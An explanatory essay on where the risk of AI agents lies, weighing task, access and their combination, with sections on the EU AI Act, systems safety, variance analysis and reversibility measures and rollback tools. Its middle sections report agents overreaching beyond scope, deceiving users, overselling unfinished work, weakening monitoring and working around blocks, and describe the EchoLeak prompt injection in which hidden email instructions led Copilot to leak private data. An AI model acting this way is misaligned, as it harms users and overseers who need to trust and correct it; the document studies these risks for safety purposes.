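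The companies decide where to put approval gates by looking at what an action would do, so they need some account of dangerous actions before they can configure anything. A defender of the access view could also claim these rules, and could fairly say that a gate works as part of the access configuration, but the choice of where to put it still depends on the action.

A rule about kinds of action is also hard to enforce if the agent itself must recognize when the rule applies. In a 2025 test of Operator, an earlier browser agent, OpenAI found that the agent asked for confirmation in 94% of test cases, up from 92% with the previous model. It asked in every case that involved a financial transaction. Payments may be easier to recognize than, say, a settings change that locks a colleague out of an account.

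Anthropic's guide describes a mode that skips approvals. Nothing automatically checks Claude's actions in that mode, but the list of forbidden actions still applies, so the prohibitions may depend largely on Claude refusing to break them. If so, they are more like instructions than permissions, and they lack the guarantee that makes access limits attractive.

### How the EU AI Act classifies systems

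The European Union has put a version of the task view into law. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as assessing risks and providing for human oversight. *Article 6*, which the European Commission publishes online, defines two kinds of high-risk system. The first is AI that is a regulated product requiring an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. The second is AI with a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which spans eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement.

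For Annex III uses, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the system's intended purpose as "the only relevant determinant". A company can't avoid the high-risk classification by having a person approve each decision, because that doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the classification.

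Two agents with the same access can pose different risks because they serve different purposes. An agent that summarizes market reports and one that ranks job applicants might both need only to read a folder of documents and return some text, so their access could be identical. Yet the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. If the agent ranks applicants unfairly, people may lose jobs they should have had, and taking away its permission to delete files or send email would not help them.

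Article 6 exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk label, but never those that profile people. A system may be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment that someone else makes. The Commission accepts that the degree of human involvement can help show that a task is this limited.

The Act's definition of "intended purpose", which the European Commission quotes, also includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider (the company supplying the system) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Commission would assess linked agents as a whole when their actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Otherwise, a company could split a recruitment system into several agents that each look harmless.

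General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. One sentence in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude them if the advertising promotes them. But the provider makes this assessment before the system goes on the market, and a user may then give the agent a new task every hour.

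The Act concerns harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is a poor guide to many of the accidents that worry companies. An agent that cleans up an ordinary shop's customer database would probably not be high-risk under the Act, even if it had permission to delete every row. The Act's classification supports the view that risk lies in the task mainly for decisions about people, where the decision itself can do the harm.

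None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now begin on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them.

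### Are task labels too coarse?

The main objection to the task view is that a short description of a task is a poor guide to its danger. "Fix this bug" sounds harmless. Suppose a developer gives an agent that task because an online shop sometimes shows the wrong order total. To clear out old rows that might be causing the error, the agent deletes the orders table and rebuilds it from the code. If it does this on the developer's test copy, the developer loses a few minutes. But if the agent's settings point to the live database, the shop loses its orders. The task description is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference in harm.

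Defenders of the task view can reply that "fix this bug" doesn't fully describe a task, because it leaves out which systems and data the work involves. "Correct the rounding code, using test data" is one task, and "correct the totals already stored in the live orders table" is another. The second is dangerous under any permissions that allow it, because the agent must be able to change the shop's real records.

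Vague requests also suggest that risk lies in the task. When ChatGPT agent was available, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page advised users against prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." Nobody can work out the minimum access for that request, since "everything" might include paying a bill or canceling a contract. The user has to make the task more specific before anyone can sensibly limit the agent's access.

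If "touches" means everything the agent can reach, the access configuration is part of the definition of the task, and accepting the reply means accepting that risk depends on access. The reply avoids this if "touches" means only what the agent must reach to achieve the goal. That description is still about the job, and it would be the same for a new employee who had not yet received any accounts or passwords.

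On the second reading, we can divide the risk into two parts. Let R(t, A) be the expected loss per run for task t with access A, keeping the agent and the environment the same. Then:

R(t, A) = R(t, M(t)) + [R(t, A) − R(t, M(t))]

The first part is the risk that remains when the agent has only the minimum access, and the part in brackets is the risk added by access the job doesn't need.

The share of risk that comes from unnecessary access can vary widely, as two invented examples show. Suppose the agent that fixes the rounding code has unnecessary write access to the live database, and destroys $400,000 worth of data in one run out of 1,000. That adds $400 to the expected loss per run. With access to only the code and test data, the expected loss might be $2, from faulty fixes that slip past review, so unnecessary access accounts for more than 99% of the risk. Now suppose a payment agent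 sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier once in 2,000 runs, for an expected loss of $25 per run. Unnecessary access to edit suppliers' bank details might add another $5, which is a sixth of the total.

The reply saves the task view but limits it. A company can no longer approve or forbid work by broad labels such as "coding" or "customer service", and the deletion of the orders table turns out to be mostly an access failure. The task view holds up much better for the payment agent.

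Even there, the task doesn't account for the whole $25. Permissions can't remove that risk without stopping the work, but a more careful agent might confuse suppliers half as often, and a bank that holds new payments for an hour would give someone time to cancel them. Neither change would alter the task or the agent's access.

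## The case that risk lies in the combination and in the agent's conduct

A more careful agent or a one-hour hold on payments can reduce risk while the task and the permissions stay the same. People who hold the third view think such cases are typical and that harm usually comes from how the task, the access, the environment and the agent's behavior interact. They conclude that studying only one of these would miss much of the risk.

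### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The idea comes from systems safety, a branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson of MIT. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Extending the spacecraft's legs during descent produced false signals, as engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which a part breaks.

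*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives a more complicated example, the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. That had been true of the original pellets, but their composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets and produced gas. An automatic protection system, working as designed, then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded.

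Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, chooses actions using a model of the thing it controls and updates that model from feedback. An accident can happen when the model is wrong. The agent that deleted the online shop's live orders table had a wrong model of where it was working, and no feedback corrected it. One remedy is to make every database report whether it is live before it accepts a deletion, which changes the feedback but not the task or the permissions.

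Leveson also defines risk differently from ISO/IEC. She measures it by how well the controls enforce the limits on what the system may do, rather than by the probability and severity of harm. This draws attention to missing controls, but makes it harder to tell which of two deployments is riskier, because there is no expected loss to compare.

*Engineering a Safer World* also warns against naming a single root cause. Investigators can always trace events further back, but they often stop at a cause that is familiar, easy to fix or politically convenient. For example, earlier incidents with one type of Airbus had involved its flight-control software, but nobody had officially labeled the software a cause, so the correction was recommended rather than mandatory. China Airlines put it off, and 264 people died when one of its planes crashed at Nagoya in 1994. A company that blames an agent's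 mistake entirely on its permissions could similarly overlook a misleading database name.

### Three kinds of cause in one incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt systems safety to agents. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
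- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, and cover how someone defined the task, which tools the agent has and what information it receives.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or carries out its decisions.

Suppose a coding agent has to add card payments to a website. It might make an error of observation by overlooking existing payment code, or an error of understanding by not recognizing that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly. It might also make a bad decision by building its own card form when the payment company offers a safer one, or a mistake in execution by leaving out error handling. Ezell and colleagues call these errors "cognitive" to describe the agent's behavior, and don't assume that agents think like people.

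An unclear task and excessive tool access are both contextual factors, so the debate between the task view and the access view concerns only one of the three groups.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the malicious text nor stopped private data from reaching an outsider. The contextual factor was an attacker's message in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed the commands anyway.

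Public information isn't enough to determine which of these happened. Investigators would need Copilot's activity logs and its reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Ezell and colleagues caution that such traces don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Knowing which happened matters because a model that can't recognize planted commands needs different training from one that recognizes them and complies.

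The access view explains EchoLeak more simply. Copilot had all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta, and removing any one of them would have blocked the theft. That account is correct and consistent with the framework, but the framework has the advantage of identifying several places to intervene. This is useful because the people involved control different things. A customer, for example, can restrict what Copilot reads but can't retrain the model. However, the framework only produces hypotheses about causes and gives no way to decide which mattered most.

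### How much of the risk is due to the task?

Statistics can fail to answer that question, for a reason the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in a 1974 article, reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin thought the same was true of genes and environment in a person's height.

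Researchers usually avoid this problem by asking about differences between cases instead. Analysis of variance splits the variation within a population into a part associated with each factor. Lewontin objected that the result depends on which cases the population contains.

The following invented figures give the chance that one run of an agent causes harm:

| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
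| Mild task | 0% | 1% |
| Dangerous task | 1% | 20% |

Suppose one company gives all its agents broad access and finds harm rates of 1% and 20%, with all the variation coming from the task. A second company uses agents only for the dangerous task but varies their access. It finds the same two rates, but all the variation comes from access. Both companies' agents behave as the table describes, so neither has made a mistake.

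In less extreme cases, the shares move with the mix of deployments. These figures assume that each company assigns tasks and access independently:

| Deployments | Variation due to task | Due to access | Due to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have broad access, half run the dangerous task | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% have broad access, half run the dangerous task | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Half have broad access, half run the dangerous task | 36% | 36% | 29% |
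| Half have broad access, 90% run the dangerous task | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| Half have broad access, all run the dangerous task | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column shows the share of variation that remains after accounting for the average effects of task and access. It can be small even when the combination matters a lot. In the second row it is 8%, although 18 of the 20 percentage points in the worst case appear only when a dangerous task and broad access occur together. So if an experiment finds that the choice of model explains 2% of the variance in harm, that figure applies only to the models, tasks and permissions in the experiment.

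The share of variation a factor explains is also a poor guide to how much changing that factor would reduce harm. At the company where every agent has broad access, the task accounts for all the variation in harm, yet narrowing access would cut the dangerous task's harm rate from 20% to 1%. Lewontin made the same point about genetics. A trait can be completely heritable in a population and still respond to a simple change in the environment, as some inherited metabolic disorders do.

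Records from careful companies could be even more misleading. If a company gives broad access only for the mild task and narrow access for the dangerous one, every deployment has a harm rate of 1%. A researcher surveying that company would find no variation and might conclude that neither task nor access matters.

The formula from the previous section, which splits a task's risk into the part under minimum access and the part that extra access adds, doesn't solve the problem. For the dangerous task, it assigns 1 point to narrow access and 19 to the extra access. But we could equally start with the mild task under narrow access. Broadening the access would then add 1 point, and switching to the dangerous task would add 19. Whichever factor changes last gets the 19 points. The formula is still useful to a company that has already chosen the task, because only the access is left to change.

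The exception is when the effects of task and access simply add. If the dangerous task had a harm rate of 2% under broad access, broad access would add 1 percentage point to the harm rate of either task, and we could state its effect without knowing the mix of tasks. Lewontin said that people often assume effects add like this without evidence.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. The invented table has the same weakness. "Broad access" covers dozens of settings, so even a perfectly measured 19-point effect wouldn't identify which permission to remove.

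### The agent's own conduct

The table of harm rates describes one agent, and another agent would have its own table. Lewontin called the equivalent table in biology a norm of reaction. He plotted the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different genes at three temperatures, and many of the lines crossed, so the genes that did best at one temperature did worse at another.

Agents could differ in the same way. Suppose that on the dangerous task a second agent causes harm in 3% of runs under narrow access and 5% under broad access, compared with 1% and 20% for the first agent. The second agent makes fewer mistakes, but when something blocks it, it looks for a way around. The first agent is safer under narrow access and the second is much safer under broad access, so which agent is safer depends on the access.

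Neither main view accounts for the agent's conduct. The access view deliberately assumes that the agent may do anything it can, and the task view is based on what the job requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats conduct separately. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards).

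METR also publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It contained 44 incidents as of June 2026. METR scores each incident on two four-level scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to the user. The levels are based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. They range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each level.

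Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

The word "knowingly" excludes honest mistakes. An agent that accidentally pays Harlow Services instead of Harlow Ltd has been careless but hasn't overreached, so METR's scores cover only part of what counts as conduct in the third view.

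The list can't show how common such behavior is. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Two came from companies that asked not to be named. The other 24 came from public documents, and 21 of those were in Anthropic's reports on its own models. That probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes, so it would be unfair to conclude that its agents behave worse than others. Opus 4.7 is an awkward choice of grader because some of the incidents involve it.

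*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer to giving a rate. The researchers examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from their own company. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, such as an agent declaring unfinished work complete. In 1.9%, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. Weaker review makes an agent's later mistakes more likely to take effect.

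Some evidence suggests that models differ. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 out-of-scope actions, meaning actions nobody had authorized as part of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. However, all 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, so they are not 19 independent events, and a fair comparison would also need the number of runs for each model.

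An agent's conduct also varies from task to task. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. If difficulty brings out this behavior, a task that looks harmless may be risky because the agent can't do it honestly.

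### Is "the combination" an empty answer?

A skeptic could accept all this and still find the third view useless, because every event has many causes and a company can't learn what to change from being told after an incident that "it was the combination."

The third view predicts that broadening access increases the harm rate by different amounts for different tasks. In the invented table, the increase is 1 percentage point for the mild task and 19 for the dangerous one. If experiments found the same increase for both tasks, the prediction would be wrong. By the table's figures, narrowing access would prevent about 19 harmful runs in every 100 for the dangerous task and only one for the mild task, so a security team with limited time should start with the dangerous task.

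This test is fairly easy to pass, though. The expected-loss formula multiplies its terms, and any two factors that multiply will produce a difference of this kind. Suppose the 0% in the table is really 0.05%, rounded down. Broad access then multiplies the harm rate by 20 for both tasks. A company could measure the effect of access on one task and apply it to the other, and supporters of the two main views could accept that result.

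The stronger version of the third view is that access changes what the agent attempts. If an agent searches for another credential after being refused access, no single multiplier can describe how access affects risk, because the effect depends on how the agent reacts. Telling the two versions apart takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a harm rate is below 0.05%, a company would need about 6,000 runs with no harmful ones.

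Systems safety also offers practical methods that don't depend on measuring rates. In Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, diagram the system's controllers and feedback, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. For an invoice agent, one unsafe action is paying before the goods arrive. This could happen if the warehouse marks orders as delivered when the truck leaves the supplier, and the remedy would be to correct the warehouse's records.

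The evidence that STPA works better than older methods is promising but limited. Leveson, who developed STPA, describes a comparison at a single fertilizer plant. A team using HAZOP, a standard method in the chemical industry, recommended 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. A separate team applied STPA without knowing about the fire. Both teams found ordinary equipment faults, and the researchers concluded that the main difference was in what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied the method to a published AI safety scenario and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

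Another recommendation is to loosen the connections between parts, so that there is time to notice a mistake in one before it affects the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) credits this for the safety of air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their errors. A bank that holds new payments for an hour similarly allows time to correct a payment agent's mistakes.

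The third view allows that one factor can dominate in a particular case. Dulac and colleagues trace the risk of landing on an aircraft carrier mainly to the difficulty of the task, whereas they attribute much of the Space Shuttle's risk to uncertainty in the engineering and in decisions about it.

The bigger practical problem is the number of combinations. A company with 20 tasks, five access configurations and four agents has 400 to test. At 6,000 runs each, that would take 2.4 million runs, and the company would have to repeat a quarter of them whenever it replaced an agent.

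## Is irreversibility fixed by the action or by the system around it?

Supporters of the task view tend to treat irreversibility as part of the task. In their view, emailing customers or deleting old records can't be undone, whatever permissions the agent has. The alternative view is that an action is irreversible only in particular settings, such as a database with no backup. If that is right, a deployer can often change the setting instead of having to avoid the action or take great care over it.

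Researchers defined reversibility long before language models could use tools. *POLAR* (2026) recounts that in classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the earlier state. So even the oldest definition depends on what else the agent can do. Three newer measures replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward.

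### Three formal measures

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to finish a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They define the reachability of state y from state x as:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. E is the average, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there, and it falls as the route gets longer. The loss is 1 minus reachability.

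This loss has an obvious flaw. Once an agent has broken one vase, the original state is out of reach and the loss is already at its maximum, so breaking 99 more adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state the agent might want to reach. If c is the current state and b is a baseline, relative reachability is:

d(c; b) = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(c; x), 0)

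Krakovna and colleagues penalize an action more heavily the more states it puts out of reach. Their baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step. When they used the starting state instead, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

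Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect under goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Relative reachability is a special case in which each goal is to reach a particular state. The goals don't have to be sensible. In one small grid world, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck.

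The penalty also counts gains in ability, because an agent that blocks its own shutdown can better pursue almost any goal. Likewise, an agent that picks up an administrator's key has had a large impact even before using it. The designer has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight as the agent runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

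The third measure can be estimated from records of what agents have done. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of action a in state s as the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting back to s:

φ(s, a) = sup over π of P(the agent returns to s after taking a)

The chance of returning to a state s after an action is generally hard to calculate exactly, so Grinsztajn and colleagues train a classifier to guess which of two observations came first. For example, emptying a table is probably irreversible if full tables always come before empty ones in the records, but probably reversible if empty tables are sometimes full again later. Let φ̄ be the estimated probability that s, the state before the action, comes after the state the action led to. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, φ̄ is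 at least half the true chance of returning to s. A very low estimate therefore means that agents following that policy rarely return to s.

Records in which agents never reversed an action don't show that they couldn't have. If the agents never used the backup, deletion looks permanent even though a backup exists. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming agents that keep learning and behave somewhat randomly. But even if an agent picks every available action at least 10% of the time, the classifier's estimate would have to fall below 0.1³/2, or 0.0005, to rule out a three-step way back. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the classifier compares only events within a fixed window of time, so it can miss longer routes back, such as a restore the next morning.

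All three measures depend on how the environment responds and on which actions are available. Adding a backup changes the result even though the command that deletes the table stays the same. By these definitions, irreversibility can't be a property of the action alone.

That only partly answers the question, because it follows from how researchers chose to define irreversibility. A supporter of the task view can accept the definitions and still argue that some actions can't be undone in any setting a deployer could build. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The practical importance of this objection depends on how many of an agent's actions can't be undone in any setting.

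### A deleted table with and without a backup

If an agent deletes a customer table that has no backup, the earlier state can't be recovered, so reachability is 0 and the loss is 1. With a backup, someone can recover it in three steps, by finding the right copy, loading it and reconnecting the application. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, reachability is then 0.9³ = 0.729 and the loss is 0.271.

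The loss of 0.271 reflects only the three steps. It is not the probability that the restore fails, since in this example the restore always works. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss would be about 0.03. The figures can rank arrangements, but they don't show what a recovery costs in money.

Now suppose that the table had 10,000 rows and that customers added 40 of them after last night's backup. Those 40 rows stay lost. Strictly speaking, the exact earlier state is then unreachable and the loss is 1 again, as if there were no backup at all. This is the vase problem in another form. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula allows a fix, which is to treat the recovery of each row as a separate goal and average the losses:

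| Arrangement | Rows recovered | Average loss per row |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0 | 1 |
| Last night's backup | 9,960 | (9,960 × 0.271 + 40 × 1) / 10,000 = 0.274 |
| A copy updated with every change | 10,000 | 0.271 |

The reachability formula also leaves out recovery by anyone other than the agent, because its maximum covers only the agent's own actions. If only a database administrator can load the backup, the loss is 1, even though the company can recover the table in an afternoon. Taken literally, the formula assigns a higher loss to an agent's deletions when a careful deployer removes its access to the backups.

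When judging whether an action is reversible, a deployer should count what the company can do to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi account for this with five classes of action, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). After an R1 action, whoever took it can restore the earlier state exactly. After an R2 action, a further step such as a refund can reach an acceptable state at a known cost. R3 actions are hard to recover from, and include those that need another person's help. The deleted table would therefore be R3 if the agent needs the administrator to restore it, and could be R1 if the agent can restore it alone.

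R3 may be more dependable than R1, even though recovery is slower, because R1 means giving the agent access to the backups. At the company PocketOS, an agent's deletion destroyed the backups along with the database.

### How engineers build a way back

The simplest way to make changes reversible is a snapshot, a copy of files or data at one moment. Another is soft deletion, in which the system hides a record and erases it only after, say, 30 days. Databases also offer transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none do. Until the program commits a transaction, the database can discard every change in it.

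When a system can't restore the exact earlier state, it can compensate, for example by refunding a charge. A saga is a series of steps that each have a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the first three, usually in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this idea to agents by finding a compensating operation for each tool, along with the inputs it needs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that compensation gets harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's work may affect what the others have done since.

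In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an early system for language models that combines undo with what they call damage confinement. They argue that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check code before it runs, so the system should act first and let the user reverse the result. Before deleting an email, for instance, it could save a local copy. For actions that can't be undone, the user would limit the possible damage in advance, perhaps by letting the agent read email but not send it.

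Patil and colleagues also observed that whether an action can be undone often depends on how much access the system has. A program with full control of a database can reverse its own changes, while one that works through Gmail can undo only what Gmail allows. This complicates the view that risk depends on access, since more access can make an agent's mistakes easier to repair as well as larger.

Undoing an agent's action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then changed a different paragraph to simulate a colleague's edit. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both edits in all four versions of the test. Another method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

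Waghmare and Sufi's test of web browsers is the clearest case of one action with several outcomes. They typed text into a page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox, but in Safari it came back only if the page had been saving it. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers if the page hadn't been saving it. Waghmare and Sufi tested the browsers in different ways, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. Still, labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would be wrong in some cases.

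### Rollback for language-model agents

Rollback remains rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works.

Cordon, one of the fuller systems, is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction. Changes to files go into a separate working copy that only the agent sees. Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks everything together and either commits the changes and releases the messages, or discards both.

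Checking the task as a whole can catch problems that no single step reveals. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a website failure. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to the team's chat. Each step is reasonable, but together they may publish the key.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. Without protection, the agent caused the effect in all 45. Versions of existing defenses stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. They wrote the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the design works as intended but doesn't measure how often it would help in practice. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. The risky workflows took 23% longer on average when someone approved every flagged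 action.

In tests with staged failures, Cordon typically rolled back in about four milliseconds, and the agent could resume work in all 15 trials. The usual undo commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, never succeeded because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking. Adding a command that removes those files led to recovery in 12 of 15 trials. In the other three, Git didn't restore changed file permissions. An agent that relies on Git for undo may therefore be less protected than its owner thinks.

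*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that recovery depends on the surrounding system. It studies cases where an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the charge went through, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

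Agents running on two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of trials when nothing went wrong. After a lost confirmation, agents that simply retried recovered in only 21% of the trials they could otherwise complete. A known remedy is to attach an identifying key to each request so that the server can recognize a repeat and ignore it. Only three of the 12 workflows had servers that did this, and recovery with keys was 33%. Sah and colleagues then added the feature to every server, keeping the agents and tasks the same, and recovery rose to 97% with no duplicates. The improvement therefore came from the servers.

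This remedy prevents a second charge but doesn't reverse the first, so the study covers only one part of recovery. The study also used simulated services, and the remedy wouldn't cover every kind of failure. When Sah and colleagues interrupted four of the workflows halfway through a change, retrying never worked, with or without the standard keys. Agents that first checked the system's state recovered 26% of the time, all in one workflow where they could see the unfinished work and continue it. In the other workflows, the agents couldn't see the problem or had no permitted way to repair it.

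Another approach has the agent repair the harm after an incident. In Xiao, Sun and Chen's *AIR* (2026), developers write rules in ordinary language that describe an incident and its remedy. After each relevant step, the agent checks whether the incident has happened, and if so it carries out the remedy and stops the task. In tests, the system detected more than 90% of incidents and repaired more than 95%. In one example, the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy, which works if nobody has opened it yet.

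### What no deployer can undo

Effects outside the deployer's own systems are much closer to being inherently irreversible. Sah and colleagues left snapshots out of their main comparison partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service. *Always-On Agents* gives the more general reason that the agent doesn't own the things it has changed. In each case below, the deployer can address the harm but can't restore the earlier state.

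| Effect | What the deployer can still do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A disclosed secret | Change a leaked password or ask a website to take down a page | Anything an outsider did with the password before the change. A medical history can't be changed at all |
| A message someone has read | Send a correction | The reader knows what it said and may have acted on it |
| A settled cryptocurrency payment | Ask the recipient to return the money, or an exchange to freeze it | The sender has no power to reverse the transfer |
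| A physical effect | Repair or replace what broke | An injury or a ruined laboratory sample |
| Harm to a third party | Apologize and pay compensation | A patient has missed an operation, or an applicant has lost a job |

The task view is right about this list. Once one of these effects has happened, no backup helps, and the harm often falls on people who had no say in how the agent was set up. Waghmare and Sufi's scale has the same limit. A deployer who adds a backup may move an action into a lower class and record the reason, but may not do this for a disclosure.

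Even so, a task doesn't always require an irreversible action. An agent told to pay a supplier might use a cryptocurrency transfer, which the sender can't reverse, or a card payment, which the card company can sometimes reverse after a dispute. An agent that needs to share a report can send a link instead of an attachment. The owner can later disable the link to stop more people from reading the report, though some may have read it already.

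### Does a delay or a draft change the class?

An email that is held for ten minutes before it is sent can be canceled during that time. Canceling takes one step, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the loss of reachability is 0.1 during the wait. Once someone has read the message, the loss is 1. "Send an email" therefore can't be classed as simply reversible or irreversible, because its reversibility changes over time.

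A delay is useful only if someone or something catches the mistake in time. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails a month, each held for ten minutes, and 50 contain the wrong price. If staff catch 10 of those during the wait, the other 40 still go out and are just as irreversible as without the delay. If nobody checks the queue, all 50 go out ten minutes later. The delay can also do harm when the message is a fire warning or a login code that expires.

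A draft is different because the message never leaves unless a person sends it. The agent only writes a private draft, which is easy to reverse. Sending is still irreversible, but the person now does it. A draft step therefore lowers the class of the agent's action by giving the agent a smaller task and narrower access, as when an agent lists payments for an accountant to release. If the person presses "send" without reading the draft, most of the original risk returns.

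The draft also has to be private. If an agent writes in a document that customers can open, customers may read the text before anyone approves it. Cordon's outbox avoids this by keeping messages inside the system until the check is complete. Chen and colleagues say the protection ends once a message is released, after which Cordon can only keep a record of what was sent and help with compensation.

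### How many actions are irreversible?

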